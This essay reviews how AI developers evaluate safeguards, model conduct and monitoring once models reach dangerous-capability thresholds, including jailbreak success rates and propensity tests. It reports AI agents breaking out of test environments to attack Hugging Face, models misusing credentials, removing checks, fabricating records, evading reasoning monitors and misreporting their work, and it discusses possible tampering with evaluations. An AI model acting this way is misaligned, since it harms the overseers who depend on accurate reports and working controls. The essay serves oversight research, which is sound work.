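Companies were still making inability arguments for the highest thresholds at the end of 2026. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Its evidence included an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. Mowshowitz recounts in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that graders estimated it would have taken 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. But no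 report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still showed poor scientific judgement.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but objects that it's unclear what result would have changed it. Goemans and colleagues' template avoids this problem by comparing the model with a named baseline, the cybersecurity apprentice. Testers can then identify the result that would defeat the safety argument. If a developer doesn't name such a result in advance, it can keep calling each slightly higher score low.

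## What has to be shown once a model could cause serious harm?

When a model scores high on a dangerous-capability test, its developer has to show that serious harm is unlikely even though it is possible. The evidence required depends on who would cause the harm. If a criminal might use the model, the developer has to test the safeguards meant to stop them. If the model might act without permission, the developer has to find out what it does when it has the chance, and whether anyone would notice in time.

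The most capable models need both kinds of evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It rates the model Critical, its highest level, for hacking, and High, the next level down, for biological and chemical weapons and for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its safeguards address both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the models during legitimate work.

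### From an assumed attacker to an estimate of harm

A safeguard evaluation begins with an assumed attacker. Its designers decide what the attacker knows, how much time and money the attacker has, and what the attacker wants from the model. A foreign intelligence service would put far more effort into getting past a refusal than a lone amateur would, so safeguards that stop the amateur may not stop the intelligence service.

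A red team then attacks the safeguards to find out how much work such a person would need to get past them. The last step is to estimate the harm that remains. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, commits the company to estimating the severity and probability of harm from weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. Red-team results aren't enough for this, because somebody also has to estimate how many people would try to cause the harm and how likely they would be to succeed with the model's full help.

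Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year at some crime, and each has a 2% chance of success with the model's help. Without safeguards, 20 attempts succeed. If safeguards stop 99% of the attempts, the average falls to 0.2 a year, or one success every five years:

remaining successes = attempts × chance of success × (1 − share stopped)

Now the developer releases a stronger model that doubles the chance of success to 4%. Safeguards that stop 99% would leave 0.4 successes a year, so the developer needs safeguards that stop 99.5% to keep the figure at 0.2.

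| Chance of success with the model's help | Yearly successes without safeguards | Share that safeguards must stop to leave 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 98% |
| 2% | 20 | 99% |
| 4% | 40 | 99.5% |
| 8% | 80 | 99.75% |
| 16% | 160 | 99.875% |

Safeguards that stop 99.5% of attacks let through half as many as safeguards that stop 99%. Safeguards that were good enough at the capability threshold may therefore not be good enough for a developer's next model, even if they work as well as before. The requirement rises even faster if more people attempt the crime as it becomes easier. If the number of attempts and the success rate both double, safeguards have to stop 99.75% of attacks.

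Higher requirements also take more testing to confirm. A red team needs about 300 independent attempts, all unsuccessful, to show with 95% confidence that safeguards stop at least 99% of attacks. Showing that they stop at least 99.5% takes about 600.

For the worst harms, developers cannot run enough tests to show that safeguards are reliable enough. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case set the acceptable chance of an event killing 1,000 or more people at one in ten million per year. Even if only one person a year attempted such an attack, with a 2% chance of success once past the safeguards, the safeguards could fail no more than once in 200,000 attempts. To show that, a red team would have to try to break them 600,000 times in a row and fail every time. A developer would therefore have to argue that hardly anyone would attempt an attack, or that nearly all attempts would fail for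 reasons other than the safeguards, which is partly an inability argument again.

The formula also assumes that an attacker blocked by the safeguards will fail. If 0.5% of attempts would have succeeded without the model, 5 of the 20 successes would have happened anyway, so no safeguard on the model can prevent them. The model adds the other 15, and safeguards that stop 99% of those would leave 0.15.

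### An attacker who tries again

A figure like 99% can mean the share of attackers stopped or the share of single tries blocked, and confusing the two leads to a large error. If safeguards block each try with 99% probability and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes 100 tries has a 63% chance of getting through. In the example above, that would mean more than 12 successes a year instead of 0.2. To stop 99% of attackers who each make 100 tries, the safeguards would have to block 99.99% of tries.

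Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single try gets past a model's safeguards. For requests for help with chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If tries were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through after about 50 tries with Astra and 12 with Neon. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker also shows that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

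An ordinary criminal would probably do worse than these figures suggest. Gray Swan takes its attacks from its competitions, so skilled people wrote them. Similar attempts also tend to fail for the same reason, and a developer can ban an account that keeps asking. Getting past the safeguards once doesn't give someone a weapon either, since a serious project would need many answers.

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measures cost instead of choosing between tries and attackers. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four models under identical conditions to find what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. Evaluators can compare a price like this with the budget of the attacker they have assumed, and $300 would not deter anyone planning a serious crime.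 FAR.AI's testers didn't break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test gives no price for them, but someone with more money or a newer method might still succeed.

### Testing each layer of protection

Developers usually combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% do.

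An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why evaluators should test each layer of safeguards separately. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested versions of the model with all safeguards on, with the classifiers off, and with no biological safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One benchmark contained requests for help with evading screening. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused these requests, unlike GPT-6 Astra in the same condition. Every version with full safeguards refused them, so a test of the finished product would not have revealed that one layer was largely missing.

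After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the benchmark. The fix is harder to judge than the original problem because OpenAI knew which benchmark had revealed the problem when it made the fix. SecureBio also had to work quickly, getting access on 26 October and delivering its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

### Rating a safeguard failure by what it releases

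A jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards, is only as dangerous as the help it lets users get from the model. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft system for rating jailbreaks on this basis. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3, with two for severity and two for likelihood.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
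|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No more help than existing models or tools give | About as much as the model gives with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of hacking |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense or special access to find | Anyone can look it up |

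The Forum adds up the scores into an overall rating from low to critical, but capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating. A jailbreak that anyone can use therefore gets a low rating if it only provides help that is available elsewhere. A zero means that ordinary security practices can deal with the flaw, not that it is harmless.

A flaw that is minor in a weak model can therefore be critical in a strong one. Evaluators can't judge how serious a flaw is without knowing what the model could do without safeguards, so they still need capability evaluations after a model passes the threshold.

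The baseline also changes as freely available models improve. A jailbreak that releases a given amount of help will then get a lower rating, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. This is a reasonable way for one company to decide which flaw to fix first, but it can't show whether the total danger is falling. If every model became easier to misuse at the same rate, the ratings might not change.

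The system is also unfinished. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the draft in the meantime. The draft deals with hacking, whereas a report on safeguards by the Frontier Model Forum also covers weapons of mass destruction and autonomous behaviour. The scores are ranks, so developers can't put them into the formula for remaining harm. They would still have to estimate how many attackers will find and use each flaw.

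### Why refusals are a poor measure

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) warns that a claim about safety is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Anthropic says a safety evaluation should measure whether the model did the right thing with a given input. Counting how many harmful requests a model refuses is a simple way to test safeguards, but Anthropic considers refusal to be the wrong response in many cases.

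A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect refusal score while failing people who need support. In biology and hacking, the model should help with legitimate work but withhold operational details that would enable harm. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. If only the first were measured, a developer could raise its safety score by making the model refuse harmless requests too.

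Testing a model on single prompts can also miss harm that develops over a conversation. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic as saying that a model may handle the first message well and respond badly by the fifth, because people extract harmful information gradually. Business Standard gives Anthropic's example of a romance scam that a user presents as helping a widowed relative find a partner. Each question looks harmless, but the whole conversation suggests that the user is looking for someone vulnerable.

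Anthropic uses a second AI model to play the user and respond to the tested model. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. This is a strict standard, because a model with an independent 98% chance of handling each message properly would have only a 67% chance of getting through a 20-message conversation without failing.

Testing whole conversations produces more text than people can read, so companies use AI models as judges. According to Business Standard, Anthropic says these judges can overlook harmful information and give higher scores to longer answers and to models from their own developer. They may also mark an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if dangerous instructions follow.

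An AI judge has to be more accurate when failures are rarer. Suppose a model gives harmful help in one conversation in 1,000. If the judge catches every case but wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, the measured failure rate will be about 1.1%, more than ten times the true rate. A judge that missed half of the harmful conversations would make the model look twice as safe as it is. Either error would hide the difference between safeguards that stop 99% of attacks and safeguards that stop 99.5%, so Anthropic recommends checking AI judges against human experts.

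### Tempting the model to misbehave

The main tests of a model's own conduct are propensity evaluations. Anthropic published one called Siren in November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) explains that in Siren, Claude models get routine tasks in simulated workspaces with deliberately weak boundaries. Something useful, such as a file of passwords, is placed just outside the boundary. If the model crosses it, the model enters another closed simulation, where it can do no damage.

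Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models looked outside the boundary, tried to cross it or did cross it 21–32% of the time. Anthropic counted misuse of what they found separately:

| Model | Scenarios with misuse |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2 | 0.6–1.6% |

When the instructions described the boundary and the rules, the rates fell from 21–32% to about 2% or less. Much of the behaviour therefore seems to come from models guessing wrongly about what they are allowed to do. But not all of it does, since GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack in AISI's simulation after the testers had specified what was in scope.

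The newest models did best, so greater capability didn't lead to worse conduct here. Oscar O'Rahilly, who led the work with Darya Kaviani, said a main reason could be extra training against breaking rules. If so, the low rates are reassuring about situations like those in the training, but are weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones, which are the hardest to cover in a safety case.

Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) adds that Anthropic tested the models without the protections in its products, and that the rates don't estimate how often misuse happens in everyday work. To estimate that, evaluators also need to know how often such temptations arise in everyday work.

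GPT-6 Cyber, an OpenAI security model that the company rates Critical for hacking, can illustrate the calculation. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that it stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time in a test with similar traps, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. Suppose customers give each model 10 million tasks a year, and one task in 1,000 contains a comparable temptation. The predecessor would go out of bounds 551 times a year and GPT-6 Cyber 7 times. If one task in ten contained a temptation, GPT-6 Cyber would go out of bounds 700 times a year. The test doesn't measure how often temptations occur, so that has to be learned by monitoring real use.

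Rare behaviour is as hard to rule out as a rare ability. If a model behaved perfectly in 1,700 independent scenarios, testers still couldn't rule out a misuse rate of up to 0.18%. Siren's scenarios aren't fully independent because they come from 26 simulated environments, so the real limit would be higher.

### Watching real use and searching for failures

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes combining fixed tests with observation of real work and a deliberate search for failures, because each can miss what another finds.

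Fixed tests are easy to repeat on each new model, but they cover only misbehaviour that someone has already identified. Evaluation awareness also distorts the results, but OpenAI found that models which did better in a test of respecting warnings tended to do better in real use. Such a test may rank models correctly even if it gives the wrong rate of misbehaviour for each one. A company could use the results to support a claim that its new model behaves better than the last one, but a safety case needs to show that the new model behaves well enough.

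Observing real work reveals failures that nobody thought to test for. In one case, a user told an OpenAI agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. This was a misunderstanding, but it weakened the protections against deliberate misbehaviour. But observation is limited because monitors miss things, rare failures take a long time to appear, and a safeguard that blocks an action prevents researchers from learning what the model would have done next. OpenAI's staff also use models differently from the public.

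A compromise is to take real conversations, remove identifying details and have a new model continue from the same point. If a task involves software tools, another model simulates their responses. This tests every model in the same realistic situations, though an inconsistent response from a simulated tool can still reveal that the situation is artificial.

OpenAI uses AI agents as auditors to look for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. The auditors change a task, observe what the tested model does and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records to replace lost data. Finding a failure proves that the model can behave that way, but doesn't show how often it would. If the auditors find nothing, evaluators have to ask whether they searched well enough, much as they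 have to ask whether testers tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability.

### Reading a model's reasoning and internal states

A model could also behave well in every test while working towards something its developer doesn't want. Researchers look for this by examining the numbers a model computes internally. A probe is a small detector that recognises a pattern in those numbers. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI uses probes as the first layer of its monitoring, and other AI models then review the reasoning and actions of the agents the probes flag.

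A model can't evade a probe just by writing something reassuring. But researchers generally build a probe from examples of the behaviour they want to find, so it may miss a kind of plan that isn't in the examples. It can also respond to something that merely accompanies the plan, such as the subject of the conversation. When a probe detects nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

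Most monitoring depends on the model's written reasoning. High monitorability could support an argument that monitors would catch even a badly behaved model before it did serious damage.

OpenAI has tested this argument on its worst incident by running its new monitoring system on the recorded activity of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In a real incident in September, a model reached the internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later.

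The replay is encouraging, but it was easier than the situations a safety case would have to cover. OpenAI built the new system after the incident and knew what to look for, and recorded agents can't change their behaviour to avoid a monitor. The September alert is better evidence because the system caught a new event. But incidents that a monitor misses may never be recorded, so a list of successful detections can't show what share of incidents the monitor detects.

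A monitor that catches nearly everything will also raise many false alarms. Suppose agents do 10 million tasks a year and one in 10,000, or 1,000 in total, involves serious misbehaviour. A monitor that detects 95% of these cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other tasks will raise about 11,000 alerts. Only 9% of the alerts will be real, and the monitor will miss 50 cases. Reviewers who keep finding nothing become more likely to dismiss a real alert.

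Monitorability can also get worse from one model to the next. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, though monitors that observed both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. These tests show that a developer can't assume the monitoring evidence from its last model applies to a new one. They don't establish Mowshowitz's stronger expectation that monitoring a model's reasoning already has little value where it matters most, or soon will have little.

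### OpenAI's safety cases for training

The Hugging Face attack showed that a model can cause harm before its training is finished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

The Indian Express describes proposals in three areas:

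- Alignment training: developers should remove flawed tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit the training environment, and track how often models recognise tests.
- Containment: developers should have red teams attack the training environment with versions of the model in training, then close the gaps they find.
- Monitoring: developers should keep records that nobody can alter, detect misbehaviour as it happens, and be able to pause a run automatically.

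One proposal for protecting monitorability is to hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that assign rewards. If the graders could see it, a model could get a higher reward by writing innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behavior, and training would gradually make its reasoning less informative.

OpenAI also wants several senior managers to review each safety case, any one of whom could veto the run. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the managers responsible for a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take it seriously, but they still work for a company that loses time and money whenever they stop a run.

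OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Much of its list consists of precautions, and a developer could take them all without knowing how much risk remains. The red-team attacks on the training environment come closest to evidence, because they can succeed or fail.

Outside assessors are now checking part of the argument. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will analyse models' internal states during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Apollo's part looks most like a safety case. As Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes it, a team of six will spend four months examining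 four claims about subversion, which means working covertly against the developer's intentions:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Thorough tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The fourth claim supports the third. If monitors couldn't detect the reasoning behind subversion, some attempts might have gone unrecognised, so a lack of recorded attempts would prove little. Poor monitorability would also weaken the second claim, since testers could mistake a hidden attempt for good behaviour. The first claim depends less on the others because Apollo can inspect the training data and rewards directly, though a model might learn subversion without any obvious incentive.

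Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect what readers can check. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but objects that it gives assessors less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

### Different evidence at each stage

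The same model can need different evidence as its developer gives it more access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and describes the protections the company emphasises at each stage. The last column of the table gives the evidence that would show whether those protections work.

| Stage | Main protections | Evidence that they work |
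|---|---|---|
| Research and training | Isolated environments | Attempts to get out of them |
| Internal use | Alignment and close monitoring | Propensity evaluations, records of real work and tests of the monitors |
| Public release | Protection against misuse and misalignment at large scale | Safeguard evaluations, plus the evidence from internal use |

OpenAI now keeps frontier models off the live internet during training. Isolation offers less protection once employees start using a model. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, staff can then connect it to the internet, company messages, code and internal systems, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. When the model is released, many more people use it, and some of them will be attackers.

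A model's capabilities can stay the same between these stages, so evaluators have a reason to change methods when a model gets more access, as well as when it gets more capable. Safe behaviour in an isolated environment is weak evidence of how a model would treat a customer's files. OpenAI, for example, shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

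Capability thresholds can determine how early a developer must produce the extra evidence. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the associated risks before the company deploys a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it requires them during development too, even if the company never plans to release the model. The framework doesn't define "sufficiently" with a number, so it is clearer about when a developer needs safeguards than about how good they must be.

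### Can these methods support a safety case?

Capability testing is more mature than testing of safeguards or conduct. Evaluators have common benchmarks, human scores to compare with and results from many generations of models. Independent comparisons of safeguards under identical conditions are much newer. FAR.AI's comparison covered four models when it launched in July 2026, although Gray Swan's benchmarks for chemical and biological safeguards now cover 54. Tests of conduct are even less standardised. Anthropic built one such test, Siren, and published results for its own models, and OpenAI says its adversarial auditing is still maturing.

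A safety case that uses the newer methods also relies on the absence of jailbreaks and of attacks by the model. A single example is enough to prove that a safeguard can be bypassed or that the model will sometimes attack. Inability arguments have the same weakness, but a mistake has larger consequences above the threshold because the developer already knows that the model could do the damage.

Nobody in the debate seems to think that behavioural tests alone are enough. Exame reports that Anthropic, in its documentation for managed agents, tells customers not to treat the model's behaviour as a security control, and to restrict technically what it can reach. OpenAI accepts that the evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who study safety cases at the University of York,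 say the debate about applying them to frontier AI is at an early stage and set out to rethink its foundations.

Mowshowitz goes further and doubts that OpenAI's extra monitoring and alignment checks for GPT-6.2 Astra would be enough in a situation where they mattered most. The model did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes an unchanged score as a sign that alignment has worsened. Checking whether he is right would require measuring, for every generation, how well a model's test results match its behavior in real use, because the score alone can't show this.

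OpenAI has identified a more basic threat, which is that a model doing AI research could undermine the evidence by altering evaluation code or results, or by giving researchers misleading accounts of experiments. This tampering might look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm. If automated checks and human reviewers missed it, the developer could use corrupted tests to decide whether its next model was safe.

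## How have AI companies changed their methods at thresholds?

Companies have had to use these methods to decide whether to release models before the methods were finished. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written framework that sets capability thresholds and lists what the company must do when a model reaches one. Companies have usually changed their methods because their old tests could no longer show that a model was safe, even though nothing had yet shown that it was dangerous.

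| Model and hazard | Evidence before | What triggered the change | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons (May 2025) | Capability evaluations | Anthropic couldn't rule out that it needed stricter protections | Strength of the safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research (February 2026) | Automated capability evaluations | The model saturated them | Staff survey and judgement |
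| GPT-5.3-Codex, hacking (February 2026) | Capability evaluations | OpenAI couldn't rule out its High level | Strength of the safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, hacking (August and September 2026) | Capability evaluations below Critical, plus safeguards for High | OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical, then found that the model had reached it | Safeguard and propensity evaluations |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, unauthorised action (autumn 2026) | Propensity evaluations | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Not good enough, so OpenAI held the model back |

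### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matches capability thresholds with sets of protections, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's released models had ASL-2 protections. Anthropic trained them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarded their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 calls for defences against sophisticated non-state attackers.

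Anthropic required ASL-3 protections for any model that reached the relevant capability threshold. As it explained when it released Claude Opus 4, it also required them if it hadn't yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for every earlier model, but it couldn't do so for Opus 4, whose knowledge of chemical and biological weapons had improved. It therefore applied ASL-3 under the second condition, without having established that the model had reached the threshold.

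When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it also released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under ASL-2. Anthropic still argued that Sonnet 4 couldn't give much dangerous help, but for Opus 4 it had to argue that attackers would struggle to get past the safeguards or steal the model.

Anthropic acted early because testing takes longer as a model gets close to a threshold. If it had required proof of danger first, Opus 4 would have had the weaker protections while the studies continued. Anthropic could act early partly because it had prepared. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on the stricter standard when its most recent model was Sonnet 3.7, which didn't require it. A developer with no safeguards ready would have had to delay the release or persuade itself that the model was below the threshold.

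*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post from the day of the announcement, criticized the decision as a retreat from the company's earlier promises. It also pointed out that such policies were voluntary in the United States, so Anthropic could follow its rule strictly at one threshold and change it before the next.

### Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

Anthropic next had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In the model's February 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests for this ability, so the company could no longer use those tests to rule it out.

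Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff instead. None of the 16 people surveyed thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software.

There is a reasonable case for this kind of evidence, since people who work with a model every day see it fail at real projects, which are longer and messier than a benchmark. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an argument that applies only to AI research. With other hazards, outsiders may try much harder than the testers to bring out a dangerous ability, so the tests have to be conservative. But Google doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it allows its own rate of progress to be used as evidence of whether a model has reached the framework's thresholds for AI research.

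A survey of 16 people is still weak evidence. Even if they were a random sample, unanimous answers would be compatible with up to 17% of staff disagreeing. Bias is probably a bigger problem than sampling error, since everyone surveyed worked for the company that wanted to release the model. They also had to forecast what better software would do in three months, which is harder than describing what the model could do that day.

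No one can check whether the results of Anthropic's staff survey match those of the automated tests it replaced, because a count of staff opinions and a benchmark score have no common unit. If Anthropic had surveyed its staff about earlier models, while the tests still worked, it could at least have seen whether the survey results rose and fell with the test scores.

Later in February, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which introduced regular Risk Reports. A Risk Report assesses a model's overall risk by considering its capabilities, the possible routes to harm and the protections together. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic has said it will seek outside review of these reports under certain conditions.

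This format suits a model near a threshold better than a yes-or-no answer does, because a model just below the threshold may be nearly as dangerous as one just above it. But it also makes the company harder to hold accountable. Outsiders can ask whether a model crossed a threshold and whether the required protections were in place, but they can't easily show that an overall judgement of "low risk" was wrong. Anthropic also kept its thresholds, and in April it was still judging Opus 4.7 against the upper one for weapons.

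Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes evidence about its conduct harder to interpret. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, this awareness appeared to have shaped the model's choices in over a third of its test transcripts, according to cheema's figures. Anthropic then had to judge how much of the model's good behaviour would continue outside tests. The capability evaluations of 2025 required a similar judgement about elicitation, but testers who had doubts could try harder to get a high score. In propensity evaluations, trying harder to elicit bad behaviour may just make the test more obvious to the model.

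### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's framework contains something close to a formal change of method. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a Capabilities Report, which assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a separate Safeguards Report, which covers how OpenAI designs strong protections and verifies that they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

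The High level covers models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it requires safeguards before release. The Critical level covers models that could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, and it requires safeguards during development as well.

The High and Critical levels in OpenAI's 2025 framework covered biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put several other abilities, including undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming in tests, in a second group for research. These abilities didn't yet meet its criteria for tracking, one of which was that the risk must be measurable. The framework therefore had no High or Critical level for the abilities most closely connected with a model acting against its developer.

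GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High for hacking. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out. Bloomberg Government had reported in December 2025 that the company was already planning as though new models could pose a High risk.

Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI accepted the burden of stronger safeguards so that it would not have to settle whether its model had crossed the threshold. A company can do this only while it has stronger safeguards to move to. The precaution also makes the threshold less informative over time. If a developer treats every new model as High, the label no longer distinguishes one model from another, and the developer has to rely on the next level up to tell them apart.

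### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that next level, Critical. It had experts' assessments and a few days of internal test results. It paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning in training and testing as well as in use. If OpenAI had waited for a firm answer, it would have continued developing a possibly Critical model without the required safeguards.

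The firm answer came 25 days later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical for hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

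Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that information about those flaws had contaminated the test. So it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra was far more successful than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version. It also found two flaws that nobody had asked it to find and that the software's maintainers didn't know about.

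Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. The model combined previously unknown flaws in the browser into an attack that escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

These results are impressive but don't exactly match the wording of the threshold. The first condition refers to "many" critical systems and all severity levels, while the expert tests OpenAI describes involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's experts had to judge that a model able to do this could do it widely. That judgement seems sensible, and if it was wrong, the only result would have been unnecessary safeguards. But a company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have used the same gap to argue that its model was still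 High.

Once Astra reached the Critical capability threshold, OpenAI had to show that it had addressed the risks of criminals using the model and of the model itself taking unauthorised action. The capability finding therefore led to both safeguard and propensity evaluations.

In a test of attempts to get around safeguards against criminal misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but if attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would still have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses classifiers, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

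OpenAI based a test for unauthorised action on the Hugging Face attack. It took the hardest tasks from the exercise in which the attack began and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to reach these targets in 56% of tests when run without its production safeguards, while Astra never tried. In another test, an automated reviewer rejected an action Astra proposed, and Astra never tried to get round the reviewer.

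The UK AI Security Institute got a much less reassuring result. In its simulation, with OpenAI's classifiers off, Astra completed unrequested supply chain attacks far more often than Sol. OpenAI had designed its own test around a known failure, while the institute's simulation gave the models a different opportunity to misbehave. Both results can be valid, but a perfect score on a test modelled on a past incident is weak evidence about future incidents. OpenAI was also still changing its own tests. On 22 September, 19 days after release, it added Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment evaluations, according to the change log of the model's system card (OpenAI, 2026).

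### GPT-6.1 Astra and the unfinished rewrite

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in internal tests, which a capability evaluation could not have shown. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had good results, so a developer that relied on the older model's record would have released the newer one.

In November, OpenAI presented the delay as part of a wider change. It had introduced safety cases, required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and made models pass a safety review before each new stage of use, whether or not they had reached a new capability level. These changes are a sensible response to the summer's incidents, but the 2025 framework gives no figure for how reliably a model must stay within its scope.

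Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds the company had first outlined in 2023. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's new monitoring was already adding about 20% in computing overhead.

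Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, appears to have still been the latest version at the start of December 2026. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 did not replace it. OpenAI (2026) describes the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit new legal requirements, with the Preparedness Framework still the foundation. OpenAI's practice has therefore moved ahead of its written thresholds, and outsiders have to reconstruct the current rules from blog posts and system cards.

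### Google DeepMind: different evidence at each level

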